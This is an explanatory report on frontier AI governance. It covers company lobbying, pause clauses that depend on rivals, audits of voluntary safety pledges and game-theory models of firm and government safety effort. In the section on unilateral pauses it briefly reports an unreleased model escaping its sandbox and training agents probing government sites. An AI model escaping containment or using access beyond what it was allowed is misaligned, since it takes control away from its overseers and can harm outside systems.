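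Anthropic said that the wording about state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft put the company's existing ideas into legislative language for a few offices that had asked to see it, and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that people take a draft like this as what the company is asking for. The complaint is fair because legislators seldom make a bill stricter than the regulated industry's opening offer. Anthropic may have judged that only a weak bill could pass a Congress whose leaders wanted none, but if so, it was bargaining on the public's behalf without telling the public.

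Six weeks later, Amodei took a firmer position in his second pacing essay. He wrote that federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The backlash probably contributed to this, though Anthropic had opposed a ban on state AI laws as early as 2025.

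### Lobbying and election spending

Lobbying disclosures show how much companies spend but not what they ask for. OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose from about $260,000 in 2023 to about $3 million in 2025, and Anthropic's rose from roughly $280,000 to just over $3 million. Meta spent more than $26 million in 2025, much of it on subjects other than AI.

Election spending is more informative because the groups that receive it have declared aims. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave in a personal capacity. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a frontier AI safety law. The New York Times reported that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state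 elections in 2026. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

By early 2026, people and companies in the industry had given several times as much money to efforts to resist state rules as to efforts to support safeguards. Brockman later signed both the White House accord and OpenAI's November call for shared limits. Wanting one national rule is consistent with opposing state rules, but he was funding the campaign against state rules before any national rule existed.

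### Clauses that depend on rivals

Companies' own safety policies also account for what other developers do. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

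Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its firm promise to pause training even if other developers did not. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in 2023, had committed it to pause if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. The revised policy separated what Anthropic would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

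That argument has some merit, because withholding a dangerous model protects few people if a similar one is already on sale. But the clauses could weaken safeguards that everyone would prefer to keep. If two developers each reserve the right to match the other's reductions, one bad decision by either would allow both to reduce their safeguards, and each could truthfully say that it was only responding to the market. OpenAI's conditions make this less likely, provided that OpenAI applies them strictly, since it judges for itself whether it has met them.

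These clauses are the most direct evidence that companies make their safety effort depend on what others do. Under the clauses, that effort depends on rivals, not the government. Neither company wrote that it would do less because Congress had failed to act.

### What companies do alone and what they ask of everyone

In November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested that the law should make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quoted the company as saying that it would wait 14 days on its own, "as an experiment". That is roughly a sixth to a quarter of the wait it would accept if every developer had to do the same. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

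Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which models the speed of AI development, estimated the effect of these steps. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the company's other research continues during the delay. If Anthropic kept up its 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. The 60-to-90-day wait would postpone it by about two months.

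Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse than the new one. Both analyses use the same model, so their broad agreement isn't evidence that the model is right. But if it is even roughly right, no proposed waiting period would provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in September.

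Anthropic did not discount outside evaluators in the same way. It committed to giving them employee-like access in September, and asked governments to require the same of its rivals. Evaluators cost a company much less than delay and may help it find its own mistakes, so it makes sense that Anthropic was more willing to go first.

OpenAI unilaterally paused training twice in 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test a model. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* covered the second pause, which lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Afterwards the company removed live internet access from frontier training and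 built a system that can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds.

An eleven-day halt must be expensive for a company of OpenAI's size, and its rivals did not have to match it. But OpenAI was dealing with its own accidents, which gave it a reason to stop whatever its rivals did. The pauses show that OpenAI will accept some expense to regain control of its models. They are weaker evidence about whether it would delay a model that seemed to be working properly.

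Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Altman told staff in September about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any developer continued a frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

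### Conditional cooperation

A company may be willing to do more for safety as long as its rivals do too. Economists call this conditional cooperation. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr tested for it in 2001 by asking students how much they would pay into a common fund for each amount the others might pay. About half gave more when the others gave more, and about a third gave nothing no matter what the others gave. The study tested students rather than AI companies, but a company has a clear commercial reason to behave like the first group.

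Consider a hypothetical developer that values the safety gained from a three-month delay at $1 billion. If it delays alone, it loses $3 billion because customers leave. If all developers delay, customers have no better alternative, and it loses only $500 million. The developer will refuse to delay alone but welcome a law that makes every developer delay.

If the companies are doing this, we would expect them to take cheap precautions alone, leave expensive ones until a common rule requires them, and support that rule when a legislature proposes it. Anthropic's periods of 14 days and 60 to 90 days fit this pattern well, as do its revised scaling policy and Altman's talk of a joint pause. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 of the companies' employees described the same problem, writing that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of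 AI.

Rival companies can't easily agree among themselves to hold back their products, because such agreements may break competition law. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would require government support. A sincere company therefore has a reason to ask for government action even if it is willing to pay for all of its own safety work.

OpenAI's conduct in 2024 and 2025 does not fit well with the idea that it would cooperate if other developers did. It opposed SB 1047, which would have bound all the large developers. A company willing to cooperate on those terms should at least have proposed an alternative that bound them all.

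Amodei's own theory is more optimistic than conditional cooperation. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices attract staff and customers until its rivals copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. If he is right, a company loses less by going first than the invented figures suggest, and has less reason to wait. But the evidence is mostly his own experience, and the practices a job candidate would mention probably don't delay a product by three months.

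### Raising rivals' costs

Regulation can also be profitable for the companies it binds. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit, for instance to keep new competitors out. Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in 1983 that a firm can gain from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure raises its rivals' costs by more. The rivals then charge more or sell less, which lets the firm raise its own price by more than its extra cost per unit.

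Suppose an audit costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of sales for a company with annual sales of $20 billion, and half of sales for a company with $40 million. If the small company leaves the market and the large one can then raise its prices by one per cent, the large one gains $200 million a year, compared with the $20 million it spends on the audit.

Trump's adviser David Sacks made this charge against Amodei's November proposals. VandeHei and Allen reported that he called them "regulatory capture" and described their requirements as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that makers of small custom models could not. Amodei had already complained in September that people accused Anthropic of regulatory capture for advocating regulation. The companies answer that they are asking for rules that bind themselves and a few similar firms. Anthropic's June proposal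 applied only to models above a threshold of computing power, and Constantin found that none of the three chief executives' plans called for a broad crackdown.

A high threshold addresses the concern that such rules would burden start-ups, but it does less for a mid-sized developer that hopes to cross the threshold or a giant that has spent less on safety. A rule that requires what Anthropic already does costs Anthropic almost nothing and may cost Meta or xAI a good deal. But a conditional cooperator, willing to spend on safety if others do too, would ask for the same rule, so we can't infer from the request whether a company wants to cooperate or to raise its rivals' costs.

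If large developers wanted these rules as protection from small ones, we would expect most of them to support the rules, but Meta has opposed review before release and Google wants a regulator without a discretionary power to block. Amodei also asked that compliance give no protection from lawsuits, though a large firm would find that protection valuable. A compulsory wait would probably do the most harm to the company with the best new model, which in late 2026 was often Anthropic. On the other hand, a slowdown that applied to everyone could help a leader stay ahead, and Amodei promised that pacing would not mean "sacrificing commercial advantage". The profit motive may well make these requests easier for a board to approve, but it doesn't explain why companies with similar interests disagree so much.

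### Talk without cost

The calls may also mean very little. A company can make a statement that requires no sacrifice whether or not it means it, so the statement doesn't show whether the company is sincere. If the calls are statements like this, we would expect companies to endorse regulation in general while resisting specific rules and giving up little in the meantime. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht 2026) observes that it is easy to say you would like to pace the frontier and much harder to defend any of the flawed mechanisms for doing it.

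OpenAI's record up to 2025 fits this explanation better than any other. The gap between Anthropic's June essay and its private draft fits too, as does a training delay that may give the world two or three extra days. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that one of Anthropic's calls for a slowdown, in June, came days after the company had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public. The timing is suggestive but ambiguous, because telling investors that a product might escape human control could either advertise its power or frighten them off. When Amodei published his second pacing essay, Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. One morning's trading proves little, but investors do not seem to have expected the new promises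 to cost the company much.

Still, the companies made some sacrifices. Anthropic put $20 million into elections and endorsed a state law that bound it. OpenAI halted its most important work twice. Most likely, the accounts fit different companies at different times. Anthropic looks mostly like a conditional cooperator whose unconditional contributions are small, OpenAI has begun to look like one since the summer of 2026, and Meta has never asked for rules that could hold up a release.

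The difference matters when deciding whether the government should act first. If companies are conditional cooperators, each month without a law loses safety work they would have been willing to do, and a binding rule would get that work done. If they are only talking, they will oppose the rule when it arrives. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), and frontier AI bills are already pending there. The companies will then have to say which of those bills they would accept.

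## Audits of what developers did with their promises

The White House set up no way to check whether companies kept the promises they made in 2023. Academics and advocacy groups have checked instead, mostly by reading what the companies chose to publish.

### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 15 companies that signed the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its AI systems. Two of them separately answered every question for each company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the answers and settled the rest with their colleagues.

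Vague promises caused many of the disagreements. The companies had promised to work on "protecting children", for example, which could mean almost anything. Meta got the point for that promise by working with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, so their scores on the vaguest promises are probably generous.

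The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13. The companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92 per cent, but a company that made no such material got full marks automatically. The eight that did make it averaged 84 per cent, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

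The companies scored lowest on securing model weights. The study reports an average score for this commitment of 17 per cent in its summary but 23 per cent in its results. The difference comes from Palantir, which is listed in the text among eleven companies with no points but is shown in the tables with all three.

Anthropic's score on weight security shows what a point means. The commitment became three questions:

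1. Does the company keep its weights in a secure environment? Anthropic got the point because it had described its precautions, including a rule that two people must approve certain actions.
2. Does it have a programme for detecting insider threats? Anthropic got this point too, because its safety policy mentioned one.
3. Does it limit access to the weights to staff who need it? Anthropic got no point. Its policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically say that they restricted access to the weights.

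Anthropic scored two out of three, or 67 per cent. It may well restrict access to its weights, but it could earn that point only by saying so publicly. It also received credit for having an insider-threat programme without anyone inspecting the programme first.

The promise to protect model weights got the worst score, which is odd because companies have good commercial reasons to protect them. The most likely explanation is that companies keep quiet about their security. Wang and colleagues accept that too much detail could help a thief, and that the commitment made little sense for signatories that mostly do not develop models. But at least one company had publicly met each of the three requirements, so the others could probably have said more without much risk.

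Public reporting is a better test because it is the only one of the eight commitments in which companies promised to publish something. Companies averaged 64 per cent on it. All 16 had described what their models could do, which helps to sell them. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had published safety evaluations that satisfied the researchers. Some of the other eleven may not have released a model powerful enough for the promise to apply. Still, the result is roughly what one would expect if companies disclose what helps them commercially and withhold much of the rest.

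Companies also judged their own compliance generously. Meta said that publishing material about its models met the commitment to share information with governments and other companies, but the researchers counted only information that was not already public. Salesforce cited a programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws, without saying that it covered the company's AI systems. Only Anthropic and OpenAI got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to give the US testing body access to their models.

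### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish a safety framework. Four more companies joined later. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, keeps a list of the results. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* showed in December 2025 that 12 of the 20 had published a framework. Of the other eight, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its own devices, and six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

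The deadline seems to have had some effect. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published frameworks in the two weeks before it, though xAI's was only a draft. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported just after the deadline that most of the original 16 had not done everything they had promised. It named Meta and xAI as well as Mistral, because a company could publish on time and still leave out part of what it had agreed to include.

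SaferAI, a non-profit that rates these frameworks, has examined their content most closely. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. SaferAI has since updated its ratings.

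Holding a new industry to the standards of nuclear power could seem unfair, and the researchers concede that low scores may be natural at this stage. They also calculated that a company that copied the best practice of any of the 12 on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Most companies were therefore leaving out things that a competitor had already put in writing.

The gap was widest in governance, meaning who makes decisions about risk and who checks them. A company that copied the best practices would score 75 per cent there, while the median was 20 per cent. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and most scored zero on having a senior executive in charge of risk. Expense is unlikely to explain this, because a risk officer costs a frontier developer very little and appointing one does not in itself delay a release. Companies may not want to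 give anyone the authority to say no, or they may have a risk officer but not have disclosed it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. The table shows each company's grade beside its record on the Seoul promise.

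| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Framework by June 2026 | Grade for framework | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Published | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Published | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Published | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Published | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | Published | D | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Yes | None | D- | D- |
| Mistral | Yes | None | F | F |
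| Alibaba Cloud | No | None | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | None | F | F |

The experts complained that the frameworks rarely set numerical thresholds and often left it unclear who could stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group, and outsiders can't tell which of Google DeepMind's internal bodies could halt a deployment against the executives' wishes. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only after its staff were already using the model widely. This is a serious gap because a model can do damage from inside the company that built it.

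The experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had retreated from earlier promises to pause. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies now take rivals' conduct into account. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

According to the index, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all published or expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines in Europe and the United States approached, but four of the five also weakened their promises to pause. This is mixed evidence that firms were simply leaving the work to governments, since one might then expect them to do less as laws approached. The law was going to require a framework, so a company gained little by delaying one. A promise to pause was harder to keep, and companies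 that dropped theirs mostly pointed to competitors.

The index also has weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter control of AI and organised an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed that statement, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't recalculate the result as they can with the White House study. SaferAI also ranked Anthropic first, but this is limited confirmation because the institute used SaferAI's criteria and evidence for its section on frameworks.

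### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. In 2023 it had promised to publish one with every significant new release. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch the release was "experimental". She said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish the documentation when it made the model generally available.

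About three weeks after releasing Gemini 2.5, Google published a short report that several outside experts said had too little detail to be useful. It later published a fuller one. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The company told Time magazine that it was fulfilling them, and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute (the renamed AI Safety Institute), had examined Gemini 2.5.

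Google had some grounds for this reply, since the promises never defined a release or set a deadline for publishing the report. But within a week of the launch, anyone with a free Google account could use the model, and calling it experimental did not make it any less risky for them. If Google had finished its tests before the launch, as Doshi said, it had no obvious reason not to publish at least a summary.

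The episode also exposes a weakness in yearly audits. If auditors check only whether a company has published a safety report, a report released a month after launch counts the same as one released on launch day. That month may be when the report is most useful to someone deciding whether to trust a new model.

No one had published a similar audit of the September 2026 White House accord by early December. The external auditors were not due until the end of the month, and the Future of Life Institute stopped gathering evidence almost four months before the accord. In January outsiders should be able to check whether each company has announced an auditor, though probably not what the auditor concludes.

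### Disclosure, effort and what firms would have done anyway

None of these audits measures safety effort directly, since companies seldom publish the figures. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company does little or just discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. In the White House study, a company that spent $100 million on protecting its weights and told nobody would score zero for it, while a rival could earn points by publishing a few paragraphs about a much cheaper programme.

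Secrecy probably makes some companies look worse than they are, but it doesn't explain every low score. A company can publish the name of its risk officer without making theft easier. A company that promises to publish something and doesn't has broken its promise, whatever it is doing in private.

Companies might also have done much of the credited work without promising to. In March 2023, four months before the White House commitments, OpenAI published a safety report on GPT-4 that described tests by more than 50 outside experts. Companies were also writing safety frameworks before the Seoul commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the first to September 2023.

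Wang and colleagues found that the seven companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 scored an average of 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that joined in September. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the government mainly recruited the companies that needed the least persuading.

To find out whether the promises changed anything, researchers would have to ask the same 30 questions about each company's conduct before July 2023, then compare the signatories' progress with that of similar companies that never signed. No one has published such a study, and it would be difficult because nearly every large Western developer signed something.

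The nine companies in the safety index offer a very rough substitute. Z.ai and Mistral signed at Seoul but published no framework, and the experts graded them D- and F in that category. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek never signed, and they received the same grades. Four companies are far too few to prove anything, especially as three are Chinese and work under different rules, but a signature alone seems to be a poor guide to what a company will do.

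The scores are even less informative about motives, because an auditor who reads only published documents would find much the same thing whether a company was waiting for the government, worried about its rivals or unconvinced of the risk.

### A scorecard for governments

No comparable scorecard of governments' own promises is in common use, although one would be easier to compile because budgets and statutes are mostly public. The short scorecard below covers the main promises that Britain, the United States and the European Union have made on frontier AI.

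| Government | Undertaking | Position in early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Set up a public body to test frontier models (2023) | Operating since November 2023 | Kept |
| Britain | Legislate for the most powerful models (2024) | Repeatedly postponed | Not kept |
| United States | Follow the 2023 promises with binding obligations | Executive order revoked in January 2025; no federal statute | Not kept |
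| United States | Evaluate frontier models for national security risks (2025) | More than 40 evaluations completed by May 2026 | Kept |
| United States | Write a framework for early government access to models (June 2026) | Written but confidential | Kept, though outsiders can't judge its content |
| United States | Produce a risk report and a system for reporting incidents (October 2026) | Under way | Too early to say |
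| European Union | Regulate general-purpose models | AI Act in force since August 2024 | Kept |

Britain's testing institute is much larger than its US counterpart. Britain began with £100 million, and by 2025 its institute reported a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The US Congress allowed its institute up to $10 million for the 2024 financial year, half of what Anthropic gave to a single political group in February 2026.

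Even so, the US government has obtained a good deal of access. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #77* that OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to selected partners because the government had asked for time to assess it. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. No law specifically required OpenAI to accept the delay, so it showed more cooperation than the published frameworks suggest.

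The government has been less open about its own work. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government announced its confidential framework in August. That framework would score zero under the rule that Wang and colleagues applied to companies. The newest undertakings are too recent to grade. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the administration's AI task force commissioned the risk report at its first meeting in October and assigned an official, Emil Michael, to set up incident reporting.

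The United States failed to legislate in large part because Trump, who had campaigned against Biden's AI policy, won the election. The British government doesn't have that excuse, because the party that promised the bill has been in office ever since.

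## Economic models of two parties who can each pay for safety

In the simplest economic models of free-riding, two parties each decide how much to pay towards something they both want. The results depend heavily on whether one party's spending can replace the other's.

### When either party's effort will do

Suppose a firm makes safety effort x and a government makes safety effort y, in arbitrary units and with invented numbers. Only the total, S = x + y, affects safety. Each party gains 10S − S²/2 from it, so the first units are worth nearly 10 each to either party, later ones are worth less, and beyond a total of 10 there is nothing more to gain. Each party pays the square of its own effort, so effort gets steadily more expensive. (A developer's first few tests cost it much less than a three-month delay.)

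The firm takes the government's effort as given and adds to its own until the next unit would cost more than it brings in. An extra unit brings the firm 10 − S and costs it 2x, so it stops where 10 − x − y = 2x. Its response to the government is therefore

x = (10 − y)/3

and the government's response to the firm is y = (10 − x)/3. A firm that expected nothing from the government would choose 3.33. For every unit it expects from the government, it does a third of a unit less. This is free-riding in the strict sense, though a mild form of it, because two-thirds of the government's extra effort still adds to the total.

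Both equations hold only when each party chooses 2.5, for a total of 5. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither party could do better by changing only its own choice. After paying for its effort, each party is 31.25 better off than if neither had made any effort.

Both would do better if each counted the other's gain as well as its own. An extra unit would then be worth 2(10 − S), and each would choose 3.33, for a total of 6.67 and a net gain of 33.33 each. A bare promise to do this would not hold, because if the government provided its 3.33, the firm would do best by cutting back to 2.22. That would raise the firm's net gain to 35.19 and reduce the government's to 29.01. With these numbers, when both free-ride, total safety effort is a quarter lower than the level both would have preferred.

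Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, analysed a much more general version, in which any number of people divide their money between private spending and a public good. They found that a small transfer of wealth among the contributors leaves the total given to the public good unchanged. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, explain that contributors offset the transfer by changing how much they give.

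Suppose a government takes $10 million from a developer and spends it on public testing. If the developer was already spending more than that on equally useful tests, it can cut its own budget by $10 million and leave safety unchanged. A levy on a developer that does no testing would work better, because that developer has no testing budget to cut. The cut fully offsets the public spending only if a dollar buys the same safety whoever spends it, which is doubtful when only the government can run classified tests.

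Faias and colleagues also describe a remedy, published by the economist Hal Varian in 1994, in which each contributor subsidises the other. In the example above, if each party paid half of the other's bill, effort would cost each half as much and both would choose 3.33, the best joint result. Government evaluators and company engineers who work on the same test already share costs in roughly this way.

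### Committing first to do little

If the government commits first, instead of choosing at the same time as the firm, it knows that the firm will respond to a contribution of y with (10 − y)/3. Each unit the government adds then raises the total, S, by only two-thirds of a unit, because the firm cuts its own contribution by a third of a unit. The government therefore stops where (2/3)(10 − S) = 2y, which means it contributes 1.82. The firm responds with 2.73, and the total falls from 5 to 4.55.

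If the government goes first, its net benefit rises slightly, from 31.25 to 31.82, while the firm's falls to 27.69. The algebra is the same if the firm goes first, so each party would like the other to see it holding back on safety spending.

Varian's 1994 article showed that parties who contribute to a public good in turn never produce more of it than they would by contributing at the same time, and often produce less. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the idea to computer security and assumes that each party's cost per unit of effort is constant. The party with the most to gain per dollar of cost then does all the work, even if the other could do it for less. Suppose a government values a safe system at 10 and pays 2 per unit of effort, while a firm values it at 3 and pays 1. The government does all the work, at twice what it would cost the firm.

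In Varian's version, the harm comes when the party that values safety more goes first and commits to doing nothing. The other party then does only the smaller amount that suits it. If governments care more about public safety than developers do, a government that visibly commits to doing nothing is more worrying than a developer that does the same.

The firm will do extra safety work only if the government can bind itself to doing less. In the worked example, once the firm has put in an effort of 2.73, the government would prefer to raise its own from 1.82 to 2.42. A firm that foresees this will not do the extra work. A government that has not legislated can still do so next year, so inaction is a weak commitment. A ten-year ban on regulation, like the one on state AI laws that the US Senate rejected in 2025, would be a stronger one.

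Governments also find it hard to promise that they won't step in after a disaster. Kousky, Luttmer and Zeckhauser (2006), in *Private investment and government protection*, note that people build too much on flood plains partly because they expect public relief after a flood. A developer can commit itself more easily, for instance by publishing a model's weights, which leaves the government to deal with the consequences.

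The worst result comes when both parties hold back and each expects the other to make up the difference. If both choose 1.82, the total is 3.64, little more than half of the joint optimum, and each nets 26.45. This is not an equilibrium, because each party is wrong about the other and would do more if it found out. But finding out could take years, because so much safety effort is hidden from outsiders.

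Laboratory evidence supports only part of this theory. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods*, an experiment by Gächter and colleagues, tested Varian's two-person game and found that total contributions were indeed lower when people contributed in turn. But some second movers punished a stingy first mover by giving less than was in their own interest. First movers anticipated this and gave more, so going first brought no advantage. In *Endogenous Move Structure and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2010), players could choose when to contribute, and they avoided the harmful order. A government probably would not punish a developer this way, because testing a suspect model less would endanger the public.

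### When both efforts are needed

Some safety work is useless unless both parties do their share. Suppose that only the smaller of the two efforts, m, counts. Each party gains 10m − m²/2 and still pays the square of its own effort. If one party does more than the other, the money spent on the excess is wasted. Each party therefore matches the other up to 3.33, beyond which further matched effort would cost each party more than it brought in.

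Any amount of safety work from 0 to 3.33 is an equilibrium if both parties do the same amount. If both do nothing, neither can do better by acting alone. If both do 1, each nets 8.5, and if both do 3.33, each nets 16.67, which is also the best they could achieve by agreement. The low equilibria are failures of coordination rather than free-riding, because a party that does little when its partner does little isn't benefiting from its partner's work.

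A credible first move solves this problem. If the government commits to 3.33, the firm's best response is also 3.33, and both are better off. A party gains nothing by visibly waiting, because the other would only match its low effort.

Jack Hirshleifer, who introduced this "weakest-link" case in 1983, contrasted it with a "best-shot" case, in which only the larger effort counts, as when either party could find a single flaw. With the same gains and costs, one party puts in 3.33 units of effort and nets 16.67, while the other does nothing and nets 27.78. Waiting for the other party to act is therefore worth far more than it was when efforts added up.

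| What counts | Safety if both choose at once | Best joint result | Safety if one commits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of the efforts | 5 | 6.67 | 4.55 |
| The smaller effort | Anything from 0 to 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| The larger effort | 3.33, from one party | 5, from one party | 3.33, from the second party |

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer had people play all three games in turn. As the theory predicts, people free-rode least when the smaller contribution counted and most when the larger one did.

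The weakest-link case leads to a worse outcome when one party finds the work harder. If the government's costs double, it will choose a level no higher than 2, although the best joint level is 2.5. Moving from 2 to 2.5 would gain the firm 1.63 and lose the government 0.63, so the firm could pay the government to do more and leave both better off. This is an argument for funding public evaluators with fees from developers, although that may make the evaluators less independent.

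### Which safety tasks are substitutes and which are complements

Economists call two parties' efforts substitutes when more of one makes the other less useful, and complements when more of one makes the other more useful. Company and government tests are often substitutes. If a company has already tested thoroughly whether its model helps people make biological weapons, a government that repeats the same test will learn little. Each then has a reason to let the other pay, unless it distrusts the other's results.

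Access to models and skill in testing them are complements, since testers need models to work on and early access is useless to an office with no one who can test them. Finding and fixing a flaw are also complements when the government finds the flaw and only the developer can retrain the model.

Company disclosure and the government's ability to evaluate it are probably the clearest case of complements. A 200-page safety report does little good if no official can tell whether the tests were sound, and even a team of experts can do little with a two-page summary. If a company expects nobody to read its report, it has less reason to write a good one, and a government that receives only thin reports has less reason to hire people to read them. As a result, reports may stay thin and readers few even if both sides are acting sensibly.

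*A Neglected Interdependency in Liability Theory* studies a related possibility in accident law, where one party's precaution changes the other's costs. Disclosure by an AI company has this effect when it saves officials from reconstructing the company's tests. Because the company pays for the report and the government keeps the saving, a company that considers only its own costs will disclose too little.

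The record since 2023 offers a test of whether government and developer safety efforts are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, developers should do more when a government does less, whereas complementary efforts should rise and fall together. After the Trump administration revoked Biden's reporting rules in January 2025, leading developers weakened their promises to pause, which is hard to explain as substitution. More developers signed testing agreements as CAISI gained experience, which is consistent with complementary efforts. Both pieces of evidence are weak, because rivalry between companies could explain the weaker promises and a wish to please officials could explain the agreements.

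### Accidents that two parties can prevent

Lawyers face much the same problem when a driver and a cyclist could each have prevented a collision. Brown's *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (1973) gave the first formal economic model of accident law, according to *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort*. Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) uses a worked example to show how the legal rule changes what each party does. In the example, an accident costs 100, and its probability falls from 15 to 6 per cent if both parties are careful.

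| Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected accident losses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Cyclist only | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Driver only | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Both | 5 | 6 | 11 |

If the driver never has to pay for accidents, only the cyclist takes care. If the driver always pays in full, only the driver takes care, because the cyclist loses nothing in an accident. Shavell has damaged bicycles in mind here, since money can't fully make up for a serious injury. Under a negligence rule, the driver pays only if careless. The driver therefore spends 3 on care to avoid an expected bill of 12, and the cyclist, who bears any loss when the driver is careful, spends 2 to reduce the expected loss from 10 to 6. Because both take care, the total cost is as low as possible.

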